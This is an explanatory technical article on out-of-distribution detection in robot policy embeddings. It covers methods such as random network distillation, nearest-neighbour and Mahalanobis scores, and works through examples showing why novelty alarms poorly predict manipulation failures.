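# Out-of-distribution detection in robot policy embeddings and its limits as a warning of failure

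## Learned robot policies, their embeddings and distribution shift

Out-of-distribution detection in robotics means checking, while a robot is operating, whether its observations still resemble the data used to train its software. That software is often a policy, a learned program that maps observations to actions. Many manipulation policies come from imitation learning, in which a person steers the robot through a task, such as folding a towel, dozens or thousands of times, and a neural network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. The network converts camera images into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, before it outputs an action. A monitor can measure how far each new embedding lies from those of successful attempts and raise an alarm when the distance is large. Engineers want this alarm to warn of failure early enough for the robot to stop or for a person to step in. The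 alarm can mislead them because policies often succeed in unfamiliar scenes and fail in familiar ones.

The largest of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are networks pretrained on images and text, then trained to output robot actions. According to Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters. Much of the research on monitors uses far smaller, single-task policies, but their control cycle is nearly the same.

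### One control cycle

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLA in enough detail to follow it through one cycle. The cycle begins with an observation, which consists of two or three camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint angles. Image encoders turn each picture into a series of vectors, and a 3-billion-parameter vision-language network processes these together with the instruction. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, combines the joint angles with the large network's results to produce an action chunk, here 50 future actions. With three cameras and a consumer graphics card, encoding the images takes 14 milliseconds, processing the whole observation takes 32 and generating the actions takes 27, for a total of 73. The robot executes only part of the chunk before the cycle starts again with new images. Arms that run at 20 actions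 a second carry out 16 of the 50, which takes 0.8 seconds, and robots that run at 50 a second carry out 25, which takes half a second.

The embedding is easier to identify in a smaller policy. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, give each camera its own image network and join the outputs into one vector. Training adjusts these networks together with the rest of the policy, so the vector comes to hold whatever helps predict the demonstrated actions. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, give a related reason for monitoring embeddings, which is that anomalies in them indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw images. A VLA has many internal vectors, so anyone building a monitor has to choose among them. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use vectors from the network's last layer.

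The part of the policy that generates actions usually uses diffusion or flow matching. Both turn random numbers into a plausible chunk of actions, step by step. To train a diffusion policy, engineers take a demonstrated chunk, add a known amount of noise, and teach a network to estimate that noise from the corrupted chunk and the embedding. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and remove some of it, until a clean chunk remains. On their real robots, Chi and colleagues used 10 rounds of this, which took a tenth of a second.

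Flow matching, which Kadam and Parsa call the current default in frontier systems, replaces the noise estimate with a direction of travel. For any partly noisy chunk A and observation o, the network outputs a velocity v(A, o) that points towards the kind of actions a demonstrator would have taken. Generation follows it in small steps:

A ← A + δ · v(A, o)

In π0 the step size δ is 0.1, and ten steps lead from noise to actions.

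Because the process starts from noise, one observation can yield quite different chunks. Chi and colleagues show a robot that has to push a T-shaped block and can go round it on the left or the right. The policy has learned both routes and commits to one in each rollout (attempt at the task). It computes the embedding before any noise enters, so the embedding is the same whichever route follows. A monitor that reads only the embedding adds little computation, since the policy has to compute the embedding anyway, but it has no access to the choice of route or to any hesitation between routes. It also receives a new embedding only when the policy replans. If a towel slips just after a chunk begins, the monitor may not receive evidence of the slip until half a second later.

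### Two sources of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a policy was trained on and the observations it receives in use. The obvious source is a changed scene, and even changes that a person might barely notice can greatly reduce success. Kadam and Parsa review two test suites that alter the scenes of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark on which many VLAs score near the maximum. In one suite, two models with success rates above 90% dropped to 0% when objects were moved slightly from their training positions, though π0.5, the successor of π0, kept 38% on one group of tasks. In the other, moving the camera or changing the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%.

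The other source of distribution shift is the policy itself. Each action changes what the cameras see next, so a small error leads to a slightly unusual observation, which makes another error more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the classic bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a policy errs with probability ε per step on the observations a demonstrator meets, it can make as many as T²ε errors over a task of T steps. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, there would be about one error per attempt if errors did not make later ones more likely. The bound allows 100² × 0.01 = 100, an error at every step. This is a worst case, but on some problems the number of errors does grow quadratically with the length of the task.

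Imitation learning is vulnerable to distribution shift because its data cover only the states the demonstrator visits. A skilled person rarely drops a towel, so the recordings rarely show how to pick one up again. Black and colleagues make the same point about high-quality demonstrations, and therefore first train π0 on more varied data that include corrections and recoveries. Ross and colleagues instead proposed letting the policy act, asking an expert what to do in the states it reaches, and adding the answers to the training data, which requires the expert to remain available.

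In theory, errors can compound faster in robot policies because robot actions are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic policy's error in execution can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system damps disturbances by itself. The proof does not cover diffusion policies or action chunking, which accumulated less error in the paper's simulations.

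Chunks also help in practice. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared policies on 90 simulated tasks and found success rates of 89.2% with chunks and 68.9% with one action at a time. They attribute part of the gain to chunks relying on older observations, made when less error had built up and the scene was closer to the demonstrations. In one task, people demonstrating how to open a drawer paused at the handle before pulling. The policy that predicted one action from the current image had no record of how long the pause had lasted, and it left the demonstrated path at that point and ended up in unfamiliar states.

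Frequent replanning does not reliably correct a policy's errors. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small errors into a policy's actions and measured whether they grew. Neither executing the rest of the action chunk nor replanning immediately shrank the errors consistently.

A changed scene is present in the first image, whereas accumulated error appears during the rollout, perhaps late, so catching it requires a check at every cycle. A novelty score rises as observations depart from the reference data, but a high score alone is not enough to identify which of these has occurred.

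### Why monitors learn from successes

An obvious way to build a failure detector is to train a classifier on both successes and failures. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that most existing detectors need failure data for training. A monitor that measures novelty does not, and Römer and colleagues give two reasons to prefer that: provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and the range of possible failures is too vast to label. A classifier trained on some kinds of failure may also miss others. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a single policy for placing a square on a peg failed in at least six ways: the square slipped out early or late, the gripper never picked it up, or it came to rest on the peg at one of several tilts.

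Successful rollouts are easier to collect than failed ones. Imitation learning starts from successful demonstrations, and teams normally gather more successes before deployment by testing the policy under conditions where it should work. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, assumes that calibration data comes from such tests. Römer and colleagues needed 50 successful rollouts per simulated task and 10 per real one. The case against collecting failures is weaker in simulation, where a failed attempt breaks nothing, and some later monitors do learn from recorded failures.

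A monitor fitted on successful trajectories alone can measure only how closely the current trajectory resembles them. Xu and colleagues explicitly treat failure detection as out-of-distribution detection, reasoning that a failed trajectory lies outside the training data because those data consist of successful trajectories.

### Familiar and unfamiliar, success and failure

That reasoning is sound for whole trajectories but less safe for the single observation in front of the robot. It also doesn't show that something unlike past successes is a failure, because it may be a new kind of success. A scene can be familiar or new, and the robot can succeed or fail, which gives four cases. The table below illustrates them with a robot that has learned to fold a red towel and a monitor that responds only to whether the scene is new.

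| Case | What happens | Response of the novelty alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar success | The towel lies as in the demonstrations and the robot folds it | Silent, correctly |
| Unfamiliar success (benign novelty) | The towel is crumpled, with a blue spatula beside it, and the robot folds it anyway | False alarm |
| Familiar failure | The towel lies as in the demonstrations, but the gripper closes just short of the corner | Missed failure |
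| Unfamiliar failure | The towel is crumpled, with the spatula beside it, and the robot never gets the fold done | Alarm, correctly |

Xu and colleagues tested a real robot on the crumpled towel and spatula conditions, neither of which occurred in the training data. The robot usually failed but could succeed, so the same starting scene belongs to two rows of the table. The example of a familiar failure is invented, but such failures are fairly common. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 200 demonstrations of each of 100 simulated chores. It averaged 0.392 on those same chores, where 1 means a finished task and a partly finished task earns the fraction of its goals achieved. Training on a task therefore does not guarantee completing it, though not every shortfall is a familiar failure in the strict sense. A test episode may not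 closely match any demonstration, and a slow robot can run out of time.

A rollout classed as familiar can still contain unfamiliar moments. Römer and colleagues sort rollouts by whether the experimenters changed the scene, whereas a novelty score changes from moment to moment. When the gripper misses the towel's corner, the next images show a closed gripper and an unfolded towel. Successful rollouts may never contain that combination, so the score can rise although nobody altered the scene. A novelty monitor can therefore detect some familiar failures, but how many and how soon has to be measured.

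The main question in this field is whether a measure of unfamiliarity can separate successes in unfamiliar conditions from failures, including failures in familiar conditions. Römer and colleagues want a useful monitor's scores to rise from familiar success through unfamiliar success to familiar failure and then unfamiliar failure. But a score that measured only the novelty of the scene would be higher when the robot folds an unfamiliar, crumpled towel than when it fails to fold a familiar, flat one. One response is to assess novelty and failure risk separately. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers detect a shift in the initial input and identify its type, while a separate predictor estimates the risk of failure.

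### How researchers score a monitor

Researchers in this field treat failure as the positive class. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of failed rollouts that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of successful rollouts that it does not flag. In Agia's definition, an alarm at any point in a failed rollout counts as a detection, and a successful rollout counts as a true negative only if the alarm never sounds. A single false alarm therefore makes a successful rollout a false positive, and a 30-second rollout checked every half second has 60 chances for one.

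Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR. It is useful when failures are rare, because plain accuracy can then be misleading. If a policy succeeds 95 times in 100, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the level of chance. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, again with 0.5 as chance.

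None of these measures gives more credit for an earlier warning, so Römer and colleagues introduced timestep-wise accuracy (TWA). It is balanced accuracy, except that a detected failure counts as 1 minus the fraction of the time limit that had passed at detection, instead of a full point.

In an example with nine towel-folding rollouts, four fail and five succeed. The highest novelty scores are 9, 8, 6 and 3 in the failed rollouts and 7, 4, 2, 2 and 1 in the successful ones. An alarm sounds when the score exceeds 5. It catches three failures, at 20%, 50% and 80% of the time limit. Each catch counts as the fraction of time remaining (0.8, 0.5 and 0.2) and the missed failure counts as 0, so the average over the four failures is 0.375.

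| Metric | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 3 of 4 failures flagged | 0.75 |
| TNR | 4 of 5 successes left alone | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.75 + 0.80) / 2 | 0.775 |
| AUROC | 17 of 20 failure–success pairs in the right order | 0.85 |
| TWA | (0.375 + 0.80) / 2 | 0.59 |

TWA values look low beside the others and are easy to misread. A monitor that flags every rollout at the first instant scores 0.5, as does one that never flags any. A monitor that waits until the time limit and then judges every rollout correctly also has a TWA of 0.5, despite a perfect balanced accuracy of 1, because a warning at the last moment adds nothing to the score.

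## Random network distillation on the policy's embeddings

Random network distillation (RND) produces a novelty score by comparing the outputs of two neural networks. Engineers give the first network, the target, random weights and never train it. It turns each embedding z into a vector g(z) that means nothing in itself but is always the same for the same z. They then train the second network, the predictor, to reproduce these vectors on a reference set, such as the embeddings from successful rollouts. While the robot works, both networks process every new embedding, and the score is the length of the difference between their outputs:

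s(z) = ‖f(z) − g(z)‖

Here f is the trained predictor. Its error is small on embeddings like those it was trained on. The error tends to be larger on other embeddings, because f was not trained to match the target network there.

Suppose, for example, that an embedding has two coordinates, z1 and z2, and that z2 is 0 in every reference embedding, perhaps because it responds only to an object that was never on the table. The target is g(z) = z1 + 2·z2, and the predictor is f(z) = a·z1 + b·z2, where a and b start at 0. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Since z2 is always 0, b stays at 0 while a rises to 1, and the predictor becomes f(z) = z1.

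| Embedding (z1, z2) | Target g | Predictor f | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The point in the last row, (10, 0), is far outside the reference set if z1 stayed between 0 and 1 there, yet its score is zero because a linear predictor extrapolates perfectly in that direction. Real predictors are nonlinear and extrapolate less accurately, but prediction error is still only a proxy for distance. The score also depends on the target's random weights. If the weight on z2 had been 0.1 instead of 2, the score at (0.5, 1) would have been 0.1. Practical versions reduce this effect by giving both networks many outputs, each with its own random weights.

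### Origin as an exploration bonus

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In some video games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are so rare that random play hardly ever finds one. Burda and colleagues gave the program an extra reward equal to the prediction error on each new screen. The predictor kept training on the screens the program had seen, so the extra reward for a place shrank with repeated visits. Their best program often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

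They also traced the bonus through one episode. It spiked when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy, passed an obstacle or picked up an object. An explorer benefits from seeking out all of these events. But someone monitoring a robot wants an alarm only for events like losing a life, and the size of the error does not distinguish these from successes like picking up an object.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little similar training data, randomness in the quantity being predicted, a predictor that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first indicates novelty. Because of randomness, for example, a program rewarded for failing to predict the next image might watch television static forever, since static never becomes predictable. Using a fixed random network as the target removes the second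 and third causes, because its output contains no randomness and a predictor of similar design can represent it, but imperfect training can still cause error.

Random network distillation can detect unfamiliar inputs only if the predictor does not copy the target exactly, because an exact copy would have no error on any input. A sufficiently powerful training procedure might find such a copy. Burda and colleagues tested whether ordinary training does so, using images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on zeros mixed with varying numbers of one other digit, keeping the total constant, and measured the error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so ordinary training had not copied the target.

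The inputs also need suitable scaling, because a frozen target cannot adapt to them. If they are badly scaled, the target's outputs may hardly vary and carry little information. Burda and colleagues subtracted a running mean from each input, divided by the standard deviation and clipped the result to between −5 and 5.

### Prediction error as a measure of uncertainty

The theoretical case for RND comes from Bayesian statistics. Bayesian inference starts with a range of possible functions (the prior) and uses data to narrow it. The range that remains (the posterior) is wide where data are missing. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how to sample from the posterior by training repeatedly on noisy data with random regularisation. The samples are exact for linear models with Gaussian noise, but not for deep networks. Burda and colleagues pointed out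 that RND resembles a special case of this method in which every training label is zero. Under this interpretation, the RND error estimates the uncertainty about a function that was zero at every reference point.

Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) gave this family of methods a firmer justification in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*. They proved that uncertainty estimates obtained from random priors never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm and shrink to zero as data accumulate. These guarantees are reassuring if the score is read as an absolute quantity, but a robot monitor compares it with a threshold derived from earlier successes. This requires unfamiliar embeddings to score higher than familiar ones, and an estimate that is conservative everywhere may still rank them incorrectly.

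*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that RND and deep ensembles are equivalent for infinitely wide networks. A deep ensemble is several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, whose disagreement is used to estimate uncertainty. This method is standard but takes a lot of compute. In the infinite-width limit, half the average squared error of RND with K outputs follows the same probability distribution as the variance among K + 1 separately trained networks.

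The two-coordinate example shows where the factor of one half comes from. Suppose the target and the predictor both start with independent random weights of mean 0 and variance 1. Training never changes the predictor's weight on z2, so the final error is z2 times the difference between two independent random weights, and its average square is 2·z2². Training an ensemble of linear models on the same points gives them all the same weight on z1 but leaves each with its own random weight on z2. The variance of their predictions is therefore z2², half the predictor's average squared error.

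Averaging the squared error over more outputs also makes it less noisy. In the limit that Zanger and colleagues study, the average over K outputs has a standard deviation of √(2/K) times its mean, which is about 141% of the mean for one output and 6% for 512.

The formula for the ensemble's variance contains the training inputs but not the training labels. Ensembles of infinitely wide networks trained to predict actions, task success or arbitrary numbers from the same embeddings would therefore have the same variance at a new embedding. The RND error estimates how poorly the reference data constrain any function at that point, and has no particular connection to whether the robot will succeed.

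The proof of this equivalence makes strong assumptions. It requires that the networks are infinitely wide, that the predictor, target and ensemble share one architecture, and that training runs to convergence on a fixed dataset, using all the data at once and infinitesimally small steps. Under these conditions networks do not learn new internal features, whereas practical networks do. In a numerical test with 10 training points, the gap between RND and ensembles narrowed as the networks became wider, including at widths used in practice. Zanger and colleagues leave open how far the result extends to networks that learn features. They also designed a target whose errors match an exact Bayesian posterior in the same limit, but the robot monitors described below use ordinary random targets.

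RND is attractive for robotics because it needs only one trained network and one frozen one, whereas an ensemble requires training and running several models. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison of failure detectors because of the compute they require and because RND had done better in earlier work.

### The RND monitor in FIPER

Römer and colleagues adapted RND to robot policies in October 2025 as part of FIPER, a failure predictor that raises an alarm only if both the RND score and a second score, based on the policy's actions, are high. The input to RND is an embedding from the policy's observation encoder, which they freeze after training the policy. The embedding has 64 to 512 numbers, depending on the task.

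The target has four layers. The first three have widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, and the fourth produces the output vector. The predictor has six layers. The first three have the same widths as the target's, the next two have widths of 2,048 and 1,024, and the sixth produces the output. Römer and colleagues made the predictor larger so that it could match the target closely on the reference data. This is sensible engineering, but it breaks the exact equivalence with ensembles, as does the networks' finite width.

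They trained the predictor for 250 passes through the embeddings from the 10 or 50 successful rollouts for each task. The score is the plain distance between the two outputs, as in the formula above.

Römer and colleagues give two reasons for using embeddings instead of raw images. First, the encoder tends to filter out details that do not affect the choice of action. Without this filter, RND on a real robot might raise an alarm at a change in lighting or background that makes no difference to the task. Second, the predictor needs less data, only a few dozen rollouts, because the encoder has already learned to extract features by training on a much larger set of demonstrations. They also tried RND on raw images and report that embeddings worked significantly better, but give no figures.

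### Variants that include actions

A score based only on the embedding cannot reflect the policy's choice of action, so some variants of RND also take the actions as input. In FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues' framework for comparing failure detectors, the target and predictor networks both receive the observation features and the predicted action chunk, and the score is the squared difference between their outputs. Xu and colleagues trained on successful demonstrations, whereas Römer and colleagues used rollouts of the finished policy. When a score could take more than one combination of inputs, Xu and colleagues chose the one that performed best, which suggests that actions helped RND in their tests.

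This version did well in simulation. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four manipulation tasks, with and without a camera that jumped 10 centimetres upwards during the rollout. In 16 accuracy comparisons on a flow-matching policy, RND ranked in the top three 10 times and first twice. On real robots it ranked in the top three in 8 of 12 comparisons but never first. It was also slower to raise the alarm than some other scores, though it usually did so before a typical successful rollout would have ended.

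Römer and colleagues also tested RND-A, a variant they adapted from ReDiffuser, which uses RND to pick the most reliable of several decisions sampled from a diffusion model. RND-A instead scores the action chunks that a policy generates and raises an alarm when they look unfamiliar. On average, it flagged only 43% of failures but avoided false alarms in 80% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.62. RND on embeddings flagged 89% of failures but avoided false alarms in only 45% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67.

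That difference varies by task. The embedding version was clearly better on block stacking (0.70 against 0.56) and rope folding (0.72 against 0.53). RND-A was slightly better on block sorting and chair pushing, and the two tied on the fifth task. Scoring actions is also a problem when a policy has learned two valid routes and one is rare in the reference data, because the policy may get a high score whenever it takes the rare one.

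### Five tasks with altered scenes

The FIPER experiments cover three tasks in simulation and two on real robots. Römer and colleagues altered some scenes to provoke failures, and for PushT and PushChair they reused rollouts that Agia and colleagues had published.

| Task | Goal | Altered conditions | Reference rollouts | Test rollouts (unaltered / altered) | Success rate (unaltered / altered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
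| Sorting (simulated) | Push two blocks into boxes of matching colour | Block sizes, box positions | 50 | 100 / 300 | 89% / 57% |
| Stacking (simulated) | Place at least one block in a target area | Block sizes, target position | 50 | 200 / 600 | 60% / 36% |
| PushT (simulated) | Push a T-shaped object onto its outline | Shape and size of the T | 50 | 150 / 150 | 40% / 29% |
| Pretzel (real) | Fold a rope into a pretzel | Rope position, rotation about its own axis | 10 | 0 / 20 | – / 50% |
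| PushChair (real) | Push a chair under a table | Starting position of the chair | 10 | 0 / 20 | – / 67% |

The stacking policy had learned to stack three blocks, but it succeeded so rarely in altered scenes that Römer and colleagues counted one correctly placed block as a success.

This is a useful test because the policy sometimes succeeded in altered scenes and sometimes failed in unaltered ones. Based on the success rates, the simulated tasks included about 430 such successes and about 180 such failures. A detector that flagged every altered scene and nothing else would mispredict the outcome of all these rollouts. The two real tasks are much weaker evidence because each had only 20 test rollouts and no unaltered scenes for comparison.

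### Results for RND alone

On average, RND on embeddings detected most failures but also raised an alarm in more than half of the successful rollouts. The figures below are averages over five training runs and ten threshold settings.

| Task | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Stacking | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| PushT | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Pretzel | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
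| PushChair | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

These false alarms would be a serious problem in regular use. If a policy succeeded in 95 of 100 rollouts and the average rates still held, the monitor would flag four or five of the five failures and 52 of the 95 successes. Only about one alarm in 13 would be correct. That share might well be higher in practice, since most of the test scenes had been altered and a robot in regular use would encounter fewer unfamiliar scenes.

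But altered scenes cannot account for all the false alarms. In PushT, the success rates imply about 60 successes in unaltered scenes and 44 in altered ones. A TNR of 0.31 means that the monitor flagged about 71 of these 104 successes. Even if it flagged all 44 in altered scenes, it must also have flagged more than 40% of those in unaltered scenes. Römer and colleagues had set the thresholds to allow at most 10%.

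The timing in PushT suggests a reason. When RND correctly flagged a failure, it did so on average after 2% of the time limit, which is less than one planning cycle. Most of these alarms must therefore have come with the first or second embedding, before the robot had done much. The 50 reference rollouts contain only 50 starting scenes, so an ordinary new position of the T may look unfamiliar. Römer and colleagues also used the same rollouts to train the predictor and set the threshold. A predictor usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, which would make the threshold too low. Römer and colleagues suggest that separate, larger sets might bring the false-alarm rate closer to its intended level.

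RND's average scores look more encouraging than its alarms. In the simulated tasks, the averages were clearly higher for failed rollouts in unaltered scenes than for successful rollouts in altered ones, as a failure detector requires. RND also separated these two groups better than the other observation-based scores in the comparison. But a single extreme moment is enough to trigger an alarm, even in a rollout with a low average score. RND on embeddings is informative about failure, but on this evidence it is too sensitive to serve as an alarm by itself.

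### Where RND breaks down

RND depends on design choices that have no obvious right answer, and Xu and colleagues note that detectors of this type can be sensitive to the architecture of their networks. Earlier work in offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded data, had concluded that RND could not distinguish unfamiliar actions well enough to be useful. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, traced the poor results to the way the networks combined states with actions, which made the penalty too hard for the learning program to minimise. With a different way of combining them, RND performed about as well as ensemble-based methods. A robot policy does not have to minimise its monitor's score, so that exact problem does not carry over, but the case does show that a bad result with one RND architecture is weak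 evidence about another.

The ranking also depends on how long the predictor is trained. In the two-coordinate example, if training stops at f(z) = 0.5·z1, the familiar embedding (1, 0) scores 0.5 and the unfamiliar embedding (0, 0.2) scores 0.4, so the ranking is wrong. Full training corrects it. FIPER fixes the number of passes, so the number of updates depends on the size of the reference set. Ten PushChair rollouts, averaging eight planning cycles each, supply about 80 embeddings, which fit into a single training batch. The 250 passes therefore give the predictor 250 updates, compared with roughly 3,500 for stacking.

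The predictor has about 21 million weights and only those 80 embeddings to train on. Many different settings of the weights will fit so few points, and they can give widely different outputs for other embeddings. PushChair had the most unstable results, with a TNR of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.30 across the five training runs. The rollouts were the same each time, so the variation came from the random weights and the training. Small reference sets are probably not the only cause, since stacking had the second-largest variation despite having nearly 4,000 embeddings.

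More training data would not help with information that never reaches the embedding. Sometimes the camera image does not contain it. In the pretzel task, rotating the rope about its own axis changed how it bent, but the images did not show this until the robot had put down one end and the rope began to spring back.

In other cases the image contains the information but the encoder discards it. Two observations with the same embedding always get the same RND score. Suppose a towel-folding policy has learned to ignore everything on the table except the towel. This helps when a spatula lies harmlessly to one side, because neither the policy nor the monitor reacts to it. But if the spatula lies where it will snag the towel, the policy will not steer around it, and the monitor cannot warn until the snag changes something the encoder represents.

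The opposite can also happen, with one simple feature dominating the score. Xu and colleagues observed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on basic information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. Such a score can detect a gripper that closes at the wrong time, but it may miss that a towel has slipped out of a closed gripper.

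## Other measures of distance in the embedding space

RND infers unfamiliarity from a network's prediction error. Other monitors directly measure an embedding's distance from the reference embeddings, or estimate how common similar embeddings were in successful runs. These scores also miss some departures, and the two-coordinate example used for RND helps show which ones. In that example, every reference embedding has z1 between 0 and 1 and z2 equal to 0. The linear version of RND detected the unfamiliar embedding (0.5, 1) but missed (10, 0).

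### Distance to the nearest cluster centre

PCA-kmeans reduces the reference embeddings to 64 typical points. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most and describes each embedding only by its position along them. K-means clustering then sorts these shorter vectors into 64 groups, and the average of each group becomes its centre. At run time, the monitor shortens each new embedding in the same way and scores it by its straight-line distance to the nearest centre. Liu et al. proposed the method in 2024 for fleets of robots, alongside a classifier trained on failures. Xu et al. and Römer et al. tested it without the classifier, using only data from successful runs.

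The PCA step is weak because it drops directions in which the reference data hardly vary. In the example, the reference embeddings vary only along z1, so PCA drops z2. This reduces (0.5, 1) to 0.5, which is in the middle of the familiar range, so its score is close to 0. The other embedding, (10, 0), is about 9 away from the nearest centre. RND makes the opposite mistakes. Keeping more directions helps, but an object that never appeared in a successful run may show up in one of the directions that PCA drops first.

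The clustering step needs far more embeddings than centres. In the PushChair task, Römer and colleagues had about 80 reference embeddings for 64 centres, so at least 48 of the embeddings must have been alone in their clusters, at a distance of 0 from the centre. The same rollouts also determined the alarm threshold, so most of the calibration distances were 0, but a new embedding almost never falls exactly on a centre. This probably explains why PCA-kmeans flagged every PushChair rollout, successful or not. Agia avoided the problem in a related monitor by removing each calibration rollout from the reference set before scoring it.

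With nearly 4,000 reference embeddings for block stacking, PCA-kmeans reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for RND. But more data does not fully solve the problem, since PCA-kmeans still flagged 80% of the successes in block sorting, where it had over 2,000 embeddings.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score skips the clustering. The monitor stores all the reference embeddings, finds the k closest to the new one and averages their distances. This makes no assumption about the shape of the reference set, though memory and search time grow with its size. The distance can be the ordinary Euclidean one or the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors a and b:

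d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine distance compares the directions of embeddings and ignores their lengths. In the example, all the reference embeddings point along the z1 axis. The embedding (10, 0) does too, so its distance is 0, while (0.5, 1) points in a different direction and has a distance of 0.55. Cosine distance is useful if length varies for reasons unrelated to the task, but it misses any departure that changes only the length.

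The main evidence on this score comes from Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, who tested it on embeddings from the final layers of several VLAs. Their version also uses failed rollouts. It subtracts the distance to the nearest failures from the distance to the nearest successes:

s(z) = d(z, successes) − d(z, failures)

This score no longer measures novelty alone. An embedding unlike any in the reference data might be 5 away from both sets and score 0, while one that closely resembles past failures would score high. Averaged over four combinations of model and benchmark, the cosine version reached an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks represented in the reference data and 0.74 on new tasks. The Euclidean version did about as well on the represented tasks but reached only 0.70 on the new ones.

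### Mapping an embedding back to noise

The score called logpZO, which Xu and colleagues introduced, relies on flow matching, the technique that many policies use to turn noise into actions. Here the flow runs from embeddings to noise. To train it, they mix a reference embedding z with random noise ε:

x = (1 − s) · z + s · ε

The mixture is pure embedding at s = 0 and pure noise at s = 1. A network v learns to predict the direction from the embedding z to the noise ε, v(x, s) ≈ ε − z. At run time, the monitor starts from a new embedding and integrates v from s = 0 to s = 1. The score is the squared length of the resulting vector.

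If the flow is accurate, it maps familiar embeddings to points distributed like the noise. The density of that noise is proportional to exp(−½‖ε‖²), so a point with a large squared length is improbable. The expected squared length equals the number of coordinates. In one simulated task where a robot puts a square nut on a peg, the monitored vector has 274 coordinates, so familiar vectors should score about 274, with a standard deviation of 23.

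The score leaves out how much the flow stretches or compresses space, which a full estimate of the embedding's probability density must include. Xu and colleagues also tested a full estimate, but expected logpZO to work better because the stretching is hard to compute in high dimensions. Neither version is guaranteed to work on unfamiliar embeddings, because the network v was not trained on them and might map one to an ordinary point.

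In their main text, Xu and colleagues follow the flow all the way, as Römer and colleagues do, but in the appendix they take a single step, from z to z + v(z, 0). At s = 0 the input contains no noise, so the network cannot predict which noise was drawn. Its best prediction is the average of ε − z over all possible noise, which is −z. With a perfectly trained network, the single step would therefore send every familiar embedding to 0 instead of to a typical noise vector.

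In one dimension, a familiar embedding of 3 should give v = −3 and a score of 0. If the network outputs −5 for an unfamiliar embedding of 8, the score is (8 − 5)² = 9. The one-step score measures how badly the network reproduces a known function outside its training data. It closely resembles RND, except that the target is −z instead of a random network's output.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding z lies from the average reference embedding μ, relative to how much the reference embeddings vary in that direction. Its square is

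d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The formula needs no trained network, only an average and a covariance matrix from one pass through the reference data.

Suppose z1 rises with the height of the gripper and z2 with the height of the towel. In successful runs, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because a towel in the gripper moves with it. The inverse of Σ then has 1/0.36 on its diagonal and −0.8/0.36 elsewhere.

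| Embedding | Situation | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Gripper high, towel high | 1.41 | (1 − 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 1.1 |
| (1, −1) | Gripper high, towel low | 1.41 | (1 + 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 10 |

In both rows, each coordinate is only one standard deviation from its mean. But the combination in the second row is rare, and a dropped towel would produce it.

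If a coordinate never varies in the reference data, Σ has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant λ to every variance. With λ = 0.001, the embedding (0.5, 1) from the earlier example gets a squared distance of 1,000, because z2 had no variance. The embedding (10, 0) gets a similar value if z1 was spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this score flags both.

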